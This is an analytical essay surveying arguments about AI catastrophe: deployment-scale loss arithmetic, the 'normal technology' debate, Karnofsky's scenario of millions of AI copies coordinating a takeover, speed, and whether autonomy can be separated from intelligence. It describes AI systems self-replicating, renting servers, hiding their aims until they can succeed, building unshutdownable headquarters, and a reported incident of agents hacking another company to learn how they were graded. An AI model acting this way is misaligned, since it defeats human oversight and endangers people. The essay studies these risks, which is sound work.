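Refusing to write persuasive emails would block millions of innocent requests. But hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for the weapons that worry people on the intelligence side, such as Yudkowsky's microscopic factory, so refusing would do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary biology, and that the hard part is the laboratory work. Their argument is good for known pathogens but less convincing for a new weapon whose design is the missing step.

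### The arithmetic of speed and scale

A model's error rate says little about its danger until you know how people are using it. A simple formula, offered here as an illustration, gives the approximate loss before anyone stops a faulty system:

L = N × r × p × s × T

- N is the number of running copies.
- r is the number of actions each copy takes per unit of time.
- p is the chance that an action is harmful.
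- s is the average loss from a harmful action.
- T is the time until someone stops the system.

If a million copies of an AI office assistant each perform 100 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is harmful, together they perform 10,000 harmful actions a day. A human assistant with the same workload and error rate would do harm once every hundred days.

If a system takes 10,000 harmful actions a day and each costs $50 to put right, the company loses $500,000 a day. It loses $15 million if it notices the problem after 30 days, but only about $21,000 if it notices within an hour. Wiener's bottle factory went bankrupt because its owner noticed the problem too late.

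Since the terms multiply, halving the time to intervene helps as much as halving the error rate. A more reliable model can even lead to more harm if it is used more widely. If the next version is ten times more reliable, and customers therefore run twenty times as many copies, the number of harmful actions doubles to 20,000 a day.

### When every copy fails together

The formula gives an average, which doesn't show when the harm occurs. If the assistants' errors are independent, there will be close to 10,000 errors every day. About 99 in 100 copies will do no harm on any given day, and they can compensate for the rest.

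Now suppose that all the copies share a flaw. They work perfectly until they encounter one unusual situation, such as a date format that none of them can read, and then every action they take is harmful. If this happens on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, the long-run average is still 10,000 harmful actions a day, but all 100 million harmful actions happen on the same day.

This correlated failure is worse than the scattered kind, even though the average is the same. If one hospital's triage model fails, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital. But if every hospital uses the same model and it fails everywhere at once, ambulances have nowhere else to go, so each failure does more harm. In the formula, s rises with the number of copies that fail at once.

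The shared flaw is also much harder to find in advance. A developer could measure the rate of independent errors within a day, but could watch all million copies for a year and still have about a 96% chance of missing the shared flaw.

Copies of a model are poor checks on each other for the same reason. If two independent reviewers each miss one bad decision in 100, together they miss only one in 10,000. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, it may well miss the same decisions, in which case the second review catches nothing that the first missed.

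Narayanan and Kapoor argue against "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. With fewer models available, more hospitals and banks would depend on each one. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread through Microsoft Windows because so many computers ran the same software. This dependence is a drawback of restricting capability, though governments could reduce it by requiring essential services to keep backups that don't use the model.

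### What the formula leaves out

Unlike a faulty office assistant, a capable system with aims of its own could choose its mistakes, and so change p, s and T. It could hide the damage, which lengthens T, or act where the damage would be greatest, which raises s. It could also keep p close to zero during testing and raise it afterwards. A developer who multiplied the laboratory error rate by the number of copies would then underestimate the danger. Greater capability can also reduce the danger, since better models may make fewer mistakes and help people find faults sooner.

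The formula also adds losses together. Ten thousand spoiled spreadsheets a day would be expensive, but no number of them would end civilisation. A deployment failure could threaten humanity only if a single action were catastrophic, or if failures hit so many essential services together that people couldn't restore them. Bundy's missile shield is an example of the first, because one copy responding to one false alarm would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and stopping the system an hour later would be useless.

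### Accidents, races and cheap misuse

The deployment view has several threat models, and superhuman ability isn't necessary for any of them.

| Threat model | How the harm happens | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in a critical system | An operator gives an unreliable system control of something dangerous, such as a weapon or a power grid. | Testing, and any person or device that could halt the system in time |
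| Correlated failure | Many organisations depend on one model, and its flaw appears everywhere at once. | Variety among suppliers, and backups that don't use the model |
| Careless racing | Competitors deploy early or remove checks so as not to fall behind. | Regulation, liability and customers' own caution |
| Cheap misuse | Criminals use quite ordinary abilities against far more people. | Security at the point of attack, and law enforcement |

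Companies were racing at the expense of safety long before AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies all competed by neglecting safety, because the harm fell on workers and customers. Regulation remedied this by making companies bear the cost of that harm. Self-driving cars are an encouraging recent case. Waymo, the most cautious of the main companies, has done well, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

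Social media is their discouraging example. When a car crashes, everyone knows which company made it, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Companies under pressure from TikTok could therefore make their feeds more like TikTok's without obvious consequences for themselves. AI will probably be like cars in some uses and like social media in others.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect countries to race each other into careless adoption of AI, because they think accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They compare this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. The comparison seems doubtful for AI agents with internet access, which can damage companies abroad as easily as companies at home.

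Misuse can grow simply because it becomes cheaper. Suppose a swindler makes $500 from one victim in every 10,000 people contacted. If each personal message costs $1 to write, the swindler spends $10,000 to make $500 and soon gives up. If a model writes each message for a tenth of a cent, the swindler spends only $10 to make the same $500, even if the messages are no more persuasive than before.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that cheap AI also helps defenders. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software, so that people can fix them before attackers exploit them. But O'Keefe argues in the newsletter *Jural Networks* that widespread access to a technology can increase risk even when the technology favours defence. A hospital that takes months to install fixes, for instance, could be more vulnerable to attack in the meantime.

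A larger gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's account is that it explicitly excludes military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need deeper study. Bundy and Bishop both found their threat to *humanity* in weapons, where one mistake can be catastrophic and an enemy's speed is a reason to remove the human check. Slow adoption and markets that punish accidents may make hospitals and cars safer, but they offer much less protection in military uses, where bad deployment could most plausibly kill nearly everyone.

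### Could society really withhold power?

The most thorough criticism of this position is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project. This forecasting group expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within about ten years. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, but that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The group says they mostly did so without going through their institutions. In the group's scenario, the adopters who matter most are governments, armed forces and AI companies.

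The figure about doctors shows that access can spread much faster than the history of sepsis tools suggests, but it is weaker evidence about autonomy. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe, though that control may weaken if checking the chatbot's answers starts to seem like a waste of time.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that people can control AI for long without aligning it. It agrees that controls are valuable while AI is close to human level. For much stronger AI, it borrows an analogy from the computer scientist James Mickens, who wrote that a good password will probably protect you from an ordinary criminal, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, if it wants to kill you. By this analogy, the sensible plan is to ensure that a much stronger AI does not want to harm people.

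Mossad is an awkward example, though, because its power comes largely from the money, staff, equipment and legal protection that a state gives it. An equally clever group without these would be much easier to keep out. The analogy only works if the AI has already turned its capability into power, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent that. So their critics also need the earlier argument that a capable system could get money, copies and access for itself.

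*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, tries to narrow this gap. It accepts that the most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but notes that they hire clever people, such as physicists, and that an AI could likewise hire people and other AIs. The essay also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI won't be more intelligent than people who have AI to help them is nearly true by definition, because any improvement in AI also improves the human team. In chess, a human with a computer could once beat the best computer playing alone, but according to the essay, the human had become useless by about 2013.

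The comparison with a human team is reassuring only if people can trust the AI helping them. If they need one model to tell them whether another is lying, they are relying on alignment again. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable systems to oversee more capable ones. That should help if the simpler system can follow what the more capable one is doing.

The two sides also disagree about what to do while they are unsure. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers measured its path better. They contrast this with nuclear war, where further observation would resolve much less of the uncertainty.

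The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are uncertain too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group adds that in early March 2020 some people dismissed a global COVID pandemic as too speculative to worry about. It is right that uncertainty about whether a danger exists doesn't justify ignoring it. But Narayanan and Kapoor support research and early warning systems, so the practical disagreement is mostly about whether to restrict powerful AI before the uncertainty is resolved.

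### Revisions after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. After this and similar incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They said they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how uneven AI progress could be, and therefore how quickly models might improve at hacking.

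The robot in the paperclip example had to behave well in harmless settings before anyone gave it real access, but OpenAI's agents reached real systems during the test, so customers and regulators had no chance to refuse. "Deployment" therefore has to include what a company does with a model in its own laboratory, where outsiders have much less influence.

Kapoor and Narayanan still consider the incident primarily a security failure. They write that known methods of control would have prevented it, and that the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. They think this supports their belief that dangerous behaviour will become visible early. It is reasonable evidence about the agents that people caught, but we can't learn much from it about any that hid better.

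Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, places the responsibility on OpenAI even more firmly. Singh argues that calling the agents "rogue" presents their autonomy as the cause of the breach and obscures the company's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. OpenAI had trained its agents to persist through difficult tasks and gave them considerable freedom in how to do them. Singh and a colleague, Samir Passi, call this freedom "delegated discretion".

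The agents' capability matters even if OpenAI is responsible for those conditions. If OpenAI had given the same freedom to agents that couldn't hack, they would not have endangered Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge part of this when they say that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will require more investment as agents improve.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argued that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that automates AI research. He is not very worried about that possibility, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure how close it is. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced.

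If later papers start to pass, slow adoption by hospitals and banks will be less reassuring, because an AI company can use its own models to do research without waiting for those institutions.

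## The case that many fast copies of human-level AI would be enough

An AI company that does research with its own models can also run a great many of them at once. Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could then take over simply by outnumbering us, even if each were only about as capable as a skilled person. Bostrom and MIRI describe the same threat but from superintelligent AI.

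Karnofsky leaves aside the question of motive for now and asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity. He then asks who would win. Humanity loses if the AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about those people even though they couldn't physically reach us.

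He starts here because very few of the things people own could end civilisation if they "tried". He thinks anyone about to build one should have to explain why it *wouldn't* be dangerous. That is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of how likely an attack is.

### Three hundred million copies

By a human-level AI, Karnofsky means one that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He assumes that the first arrives around 2036, and takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such a system would need:

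1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 300 million years.

The company could run 300 million copies for a year each with the same amount of computing it used for training. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. If training took three months, the machines used for it could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

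Training a model costs much more than running a copy of it because the model learns from far more material than anyone could get through in a lifetime, while each copy only has to do its own work. The company also pays for training only once, however many copies it runs. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs very little to run on one computer.

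The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of the computing needed to train the system to the computing needed to run one copy. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies. If researchers found a way to train the same system with a thousandth of the computing, the computers used for training could run only 300,000 copies for a year. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of a year's world output, so a company that could afford them would have to own an extraordinary number of chips.

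But the training computers may not limit the number of copies for long. A commenter on *Counting AGIs*, an article about how many human-level AIs there would be at first, argues that within a few months such AIs would be running on most of the world's computing hardware. Karnofsky also expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more machines and research how to run more copies on each machine.

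### How many agents could run now

Since Karnofsky wrote, developers have found that models give better answers when they do more computation per answer, which makes each copy more expensive to run. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 a task at its highest setting on one reasoning test, and concludes that Karnofsky's scenario is much less plausible if the first human-level systems cost as much to run. Toby Ord writes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if each task takes 100 times as much computing, a company can use a new model for only 1% as many tasks. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would then become three million, which is still more than the staff of the world's largest employer.

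The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the expense is temporary. A company can use a model's slow, costly answers to train the next model, which gives similar answers quickly and cheaply. Running costs were already falling about tenfold a year by the same article's estimate, a rate that would offset a hundredfold increase in two years.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have since made several estimates from actual or planned hardware. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) start from the roughly 19 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, that they think GPT-5 produced each day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5 would equal about 80 million people. However, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of human programming, which lowers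 the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. They combine the two methods and settle on about 7 million.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, a strong open model. The total ranges from 500 million a second, for requests that include a lot of background material, to 20 billion a second for short ones. At 35 tokens a second per session, the minimum Epoch assumes each user wants, that is enough for 14 million to 570 million simultaneous sessions. Agents' work is usually towards the lower end because agents have to keep track of so much material.

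The largest numbers come from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Li and Bye count the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 to 2027, given the expected supply of memory. Many of those chips therefore don't exist yet.

| Estimate | Hardware | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | As much as it takes to train the first human-level AI | Human-level AIs, each running for a year | About 300 million |
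| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's computers for running models in 2025 | Human workers' worth of output, on tasks AI could already do | 7 million (90% interval: 400,000 to 300 million) |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 | Simultaneous sessions of one open model | 14 million to 570 million |
| Li and Bye | Chips produced from 2025 to 2027 | Agents running continuously | Tens to hundreds of millions with the best models, 1.9 billion with a cheaper one |

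An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about as many hours as four full-time employees. The 1.9 billion cheaper agents would therefore work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

The world's capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times. Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the index behind this figure also counts memory and the links between chips, which often limit how many agents a chip can serve.

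AI therefore looks likely to reach Karnofsky's number of workers long before 2036, but these estimates don't show that the agents could do the work of human employees. Denain and colleagues count only tasks that AI could already do, and Li and Bye count hours, whose quality they say varies. If a hundred million agents all get stuck at the same point in a project, they can't replace a hundred million remote employees.

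### Speed

Copies could also outpace people. To explain the danger, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch shows people a slow-motion film in which a crowd near a train hardly moves. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, he then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world that decide and act 10 million times faster than we do. We would seem like plants to these systems, and they might show us as little regard as we show plants.

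Critch has tried this on about 30 people, and the half who watched the film seemed to spend much longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. This is evidence that the film is persuasive, but not that its speed is realistic.

The factor of 10 million seems to come from dividing a computer chip's billion cycles a second by the hundred or so times a second that a brain cell can fire. That compares the speed of components rather than the speed of thought, since a model needs an enormous number of chip operations to produce a single word. Based on Epoch's figures, a session that produces 35 tokens a second is only about four times as fast as a person who thinks at 380 words a minute.

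One commenter under Critch's post considers a hundredfold speed-up "totally plausible" and thinks the argument still mostly holds at that speed. This seems right, since an AI working at 100 times human speed would do more than a month of work while its supervisor slept for eight hours.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), makes the case without using any particular number. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) The argument is that AI may make events move faster, leaving people less time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, and therefore less control. Eventually they might have almost none, and a future that nobody is choosing would probably be bad.

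Grace and colleagues compare this to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before braking, and better brakes can't shorten that distance. Similarly, an off switch can't prevent what a machine does before someone reacts, as Wiener saw in 1960.

AI Impacts distinguishes several things that could speed up: the actions of AI systems, the development of new ones, the invention of other technologies such as weapons, and changes in society. Only the first depends solely on how people run a given model. An unintelligent program can place orders in a millisecond, but it can't invent weapons however fast it runs, so some of this argument also depends on capability.

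The same page lists several replies. AI could speed up the detection of dangers as well as the dangers themselves. Deliberate steering may have contributed little to civilisation's survival so far. The argument would also justify alarm about many other technologies, most of which turned out fine.

The point about detection is a good one, and some cars already brake by themselves, but the driver no longer makes that decision. People who hand their defences to fast AI have to be able to trust it. In the worst version of Karnofsky's scenario they can't, because the AIs they turn to for help are cooperating with the attackers.

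### Copying without permission

In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies make most of the copies themselves because copies are profitable. He also considers a world in which people are more careful and run only a few human-level AIs. Many computers would still be available to rent, a situation he describes in Carl Shulman's words as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could break into a few servers, recruit some human allies and earn money to rent more machines. The operation might look like a small investment firm to outsiders.

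Researchers have tested parts of this case. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), of Fudan University in Shanghai, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 AI systems could make a running copy of themselves. These included small models, one of which had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and could fit on a personal computer. More capable models tended to do better. The systems already had access to their own files, though, so copying themselves was more like installing a program than escaping from a company.

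The UK AI Security Institute set harder tasks in *RepliBench* (2025), which covers getting money and computers, taking a model's files from its owner, and keeping a copy running. The institute concluded that none of the five leading models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine on the hardest versions. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep their copies running reliably.

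Those failures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because AI agents have since become much better at hacking. The success of the small models is more informative, because it shows that a model needs very little intelligence to copy itself. Doing so without being caught takes a good deal more. Each copy of a small model is also only as capable as the original, so even a very large number of them would not be the population of human-level AIs that Karnofsky has in mind.

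### Would the copies work together?

Three hundred million people with a common enemy would still have to coordinate to act as an army, and Karnofsky mostly assumes that AIs would coordinate. He says that they would have many ways to communicate, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other, but communication is the easy part of coordination. Copies of one model share its skills and habits, but each has its own task and information. If training has taught every copy to care about finishing *its own* task, the copies could still compete for the same server.

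Copies can also duplicate each other's work. If you ask a thousand identical researchers for their best idea, many will suggest the same one. A company can reduce this by giving the copies different instructions and information, but then it must organise them. A manager given a million new employees would need job descriptions, several layers of supervisors and some way to stop the employees from undoing each other's work.

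This is a serious objection to the idea that a huge workforce would be useful in its first week, but it's less convincing over a few years. Companies would have time to learn, AIs could supervise other AIs, and much scientific research divides into pieces that separate teams can do. The attackers also wouldn't need all 300 million copies, since they would still have three million if only one in a hundred was useful.

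Similarity also helps the defenders. If investigators catch one copy hiding its aims, they have learned something about every copy, and the company can withdraw all of them together. A human conspiracy can survive the arrest of one member because the others may be very different. Karnofsky expects people to see some warning signs but doubts that scattered incidents of theft or lying would make the world give up AI. He thinks most of the AIs would behave well until they had a real chance of success, as rebels do before a revolution. That would require millions of copies to wait for the right moment, which is much more than being in the same place with the same grievance.

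Rivalry between countries also complicates the 2036 scenario. Governments would probably fund and direct the first human-level systems, and competing governments would train theirs for opposite purposes, which should make cooperation among all the world's AIs less likely. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between human owners doesn't help if the AIs would rather side with each other, because what matters then is the total strength of AIs against that of people. His conclusion follows from that condition, but the condition assumes the coordination in dispute. Military competition might also help a hostile AI, because it would encourage governments to build fortified research sites with their own power supplies, which would suit the AI's purposes.

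### The physical world

The AIs' servers would be in buildings that people can find. If an attack became obvious, governments could destroy or disconnect a few large datacentres and eliminate most of the attackers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would first need at least one headquarters that people couldn't shut down. Human allies might rent the property for them, or the AIs might take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal jobs. A headquarters could then grow until attacking it no longer seemed worth the losses, as is the case with many small countries today.

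Faster decisions speed up some tasks more than others. A drone that doesn't have to wait for an operator's approval can leave sooner, but it still has to fly to its target. Making it fly 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy, because the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed. Physical or bureaucratic limits also slow down factories, drug trials and building permits.

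Other steps involve only computers and conversation. A fast AI could talk to thousands of people at once, as a commenter under Critch's post points out, and think carefully before every sentence while seeming to answer immediately. It could also trade and write software without waiting for factories. Physical delays would do little to slow the early, secretive part of a takeover. They would matter most at the end, when the AIs had to defeat armies. Karnofsky mentions ways around this, such as using biological weapons or seizing control of existing military equipment. The AIs would have less to manufacture if governments had already connected many weapons to AI.

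### Has the intelligence view already won?

Karnofsky's AIs would seem ordinary only in comparison with a superintelligence. He suggests that each might have skills comparable to those of unusually well-paid people, including scientists, software engineers and financial traders. No AI system had that range of skills when he wrote. Someone who thinks the danger comes from intelligence could reasonably object that he assumes a dangerous level of intelligence and then supposes 300 million copies of it.

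Neither human-level intelligence nor a large number of copies would be enough on its own to defeat humanity. Three hundred million copies of the bank program that freezes accounts could cause chaos, but they couldn't plan a takeover or recruit anyone. One human-level AI, working at human speed and unable to copy itself, would be about as dangerous as one talented criminal without a body. In the loss formula, more copies multiply the damage, but in Karnofsky's argument they add little danger until each one can plan, earn money and deceive people.

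A defender of the intelligence view might add that the whole population is a superintelligence, since together it could outthink any human organisation. Bostrom calls this a "collective superintelligence", and MIRI's minimum example, the very fast nation of brilliant scientists, is close to it. Whatever the population is called, people can make it weaker by running fewer copies or running them more slowly, and neither would make a single superintelligent planner any less clever. But if Karnofsky is right about the dry tinder, it would not be enough for one company to limit its own copies. The limit would also have to cover every computer that an escaped copy could rent or break into.

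## Whether intelligence can be separated from autonomy

Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs being both skilled and very numerous. Other researchers define the danger as a combination of properties, so a system that lacks one of them falls outside the worst category. If they are right, people could keep most of the benefits of intelligence by leaving out another property, such as autonomy. This only works if developers can separate the properties.

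### Danger as a combination

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees the danger in AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks. He wants governments to prevent AI that matches or exceeds the best humans on all three, partly by capping computing power and making developers liable for harm.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the essay's website, Aguirre considers systems that lack some of these properties. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo is superb at Go but can do nothing else. He thinks systems like these, with only one of the properties, are the least problematic kinds of AI, while systems with two are more useful but take much more effort to manage. He calls any controllable system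 that does not have all three properties "Tool AI". He compares it to a chainsaw, which can hurt you but is not inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, choose a different set of factors: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such failures. Their example of intelligence without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed. The example is less reassuring than it seems, because even a very limited means of communication can convey a lot if someone is reading it. Many people with the condition can still move their eyes, and one of them, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, dictated a memoir by blinking.

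Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A program that estimates the chance of a tumour in a scan lacks it if its training rewards only accuracy. It would acquire a slight preference if its developers gave scans with tumours twice as much weight in training as healthy scans.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also has three conditions:

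- advanced capability: the system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion;
- agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world;
- strategic awareness: that model is good enough to show what the system would gain from having power over people.

AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack strategic awareness too. He chose three conditions that are closer to necessary than sufficient, so meeting them all does not by itself make a system dangerous.

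Carlsmith's list does not include affordances, so a system that can only answer questions may still qualify if it chooses its answers to advance its objectives. This matters when the three accounts are applied to the bank program that freezes accounts and the biology model whose answers go to one scientist.

| Account | The bank program | The biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Autonomous, but neither general nor capable, so among the least problematic | Capable but specialised and closely supervised, so a tool |
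| Bengio and colleagues | Too little intelligence to escape control | Very few affordances, so little risk of losing control of it, with or without goals |
| Carlsmith | Doesn't plan, so outside his argument | Could qualify, if it plans its answers and understands what power would do for it |

All three accounts treat the bank program as a minor worry, which is right if the worry is an AI takeover. Carlsmith reasons that a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't resist when people step in. But its existing power could be enormous. The missile shield that Bundy opposed, for example, could have done great harm without gaining any more power.

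*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence as dimensions that matter differently in different disasters, not as a checklist. For example, a system with little autonomy could help a malicious user, and limited systems could become hard to control at sufficient scale. This account is more accurate than the claim that danger needs several properties together, which is plausible for an AI that escapes control but much less so for misuse and accidents.

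### An AI without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose to build a Scientist AI, which would be intelligent but have no goals and as little ability to act on the world as possible. Its world model would produce theories that could explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. Its inference machine would then answer questions with probabilities, calculated by averaging over these theories.

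Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant proposes to raise the pressure in a tank. Two theories fit the data equally well, and one puts the chance of an explosion at 1% while the other puts it at 9%. The Scientist AI would report the average, 5%. If the plant's limit is 2%, the Scientist AI would block the proposal. An ordinary model that used only the 1% theory would have allowed it.

The Scientist AI's only action is to report a probability, and its training has a single correct answer for each question, so in principle it cannot choose an answer for its effect on people. A truthful forecast can still change events, as when a poll discourages voters, so Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI has no influence. They acknowledge that real systems would only approximate the correct answers. Researchers have tried the underlying methods only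 on short theories in specialised fields, so nobody yet knows whether a Scientist AI could match the best ordinary models.

The separation would also be easy to undo. Someone could write a program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and reports the result. The loop would have goals and affordances, although the model inside it hadn't changed. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to screen dangerous requests, along with laws and security measures. So even a model with no goals of its own would be safe only while the people controlling it wanted to keep it that way.

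### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues make the clearest case that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They imagine a single agent with a fixed model, tools and computer, and vary only the user's role. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
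|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It suggests search terms and summarises reports when the user asks. |
| 2 | Collaborator | It drafts a plan that the user can edit, and they divide the work. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | It does the work, but asks the user which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. |
| 4 | Approver | It works alone and stops only for passwords, obstacles or important decisions. |
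| 5 | Observer | It delivers a finished report. The user can watch it or switch it off, but can't steer it. |

A strong model can work at any of these levels, but a higher level is not always more dangerous. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs only one click before it can earn money by itself may be about as risky as a level 5 agent. They also worry that users will approve requests without reading them.

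Their proposed test of autonomy is harder to separate from capability. An evaluator lets the agent attempt some tasks alone, then adds more and more human help until the agent passes. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. A more capable model would therefore tend to get a higher level even if the agent's design hadn't changed.

Other researchers build capability into the definition of autonomy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the highest level of task complexity at which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 80%, an agent that succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 85% of two-step tasks and 60% of three-step tasks has an autonomy level of two. The calculation doesn't involve the user. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) requires independent reasoning for autonomy and therefore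 excludes trading algorithms. By that standard the bank program isn't autonomous either, although it runs all day without supervision.

Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the two meanings of autonomy described earlier. People can take away a capable model's *permission* to act alone whenever they like, but the *ability* to finish long tasks without help is a kind of capability. The main uncertainty is about goals, because a model with goals of its own may try to get around a company's restrictions on acting alone.

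Carlsmith sees reasons both to think that intelligence can be separated from autonomy and to doubt it. Translation and protein classification don't seem to require planning or an understanding of power, and much of the economy might run on specialised systems like these. But planning is useful for many other tasks. Building a system that plans might also be the cheapest way to get a capable one, or planning might emerge as a by-product of training. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that intelligence and autonomy go together. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, they write that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, even if the developers want docile tools.

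### Why people might turn tools into agents

Karnofsky once used the example of Google Maps to defend building AI as a tool rather than an agent. The program calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would also drive there. In most software, calculating and acting are separate steps, so programmers can leave out the acting.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern quotes this example and argues that people won't leave autonomy out for long. Drivers want to reach their destination, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there. Having a person approve every step also slows the work. Suppose a model takes nine minutes to do a job and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves only a tenth of the time. But if the next model takes 54 seconds, approval takes more than half the total, and removing the person more than doubles the speed.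 As models get faster, approval therefore takes up a larger share of the time, and any company that keeps it falls further behind competitors that don't.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at learns faster. For example, an engineer might be looking for a leak in a pipe with 1,000 sections, and be able to test whether the leak lies before or after any given point. Ten tests are enough to find the leaking section if the engineer chooses each point after seeing the last result, but they only narrow the search to about 90 sections if all ten points are fixed in advance. Similarly, an AI might choose which data to learn from, how long to think or which experiment to run. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose just to answer questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has learned when acting doesn't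 help.

A system can choose what to learn from without having wide power to act, which weakens the argument about learning. The engineer needed to choose where to test but didn't need permission to dig up the road, and an AI that picks its own training examples doesn't need a bank account. Bengio and colleagues think a Scientist AI could help to design experiments that people then carry out. This would provide part of the advantage of choosing one's own tests, though less of it in fields where a system has to try thousands of actions and see what happens.

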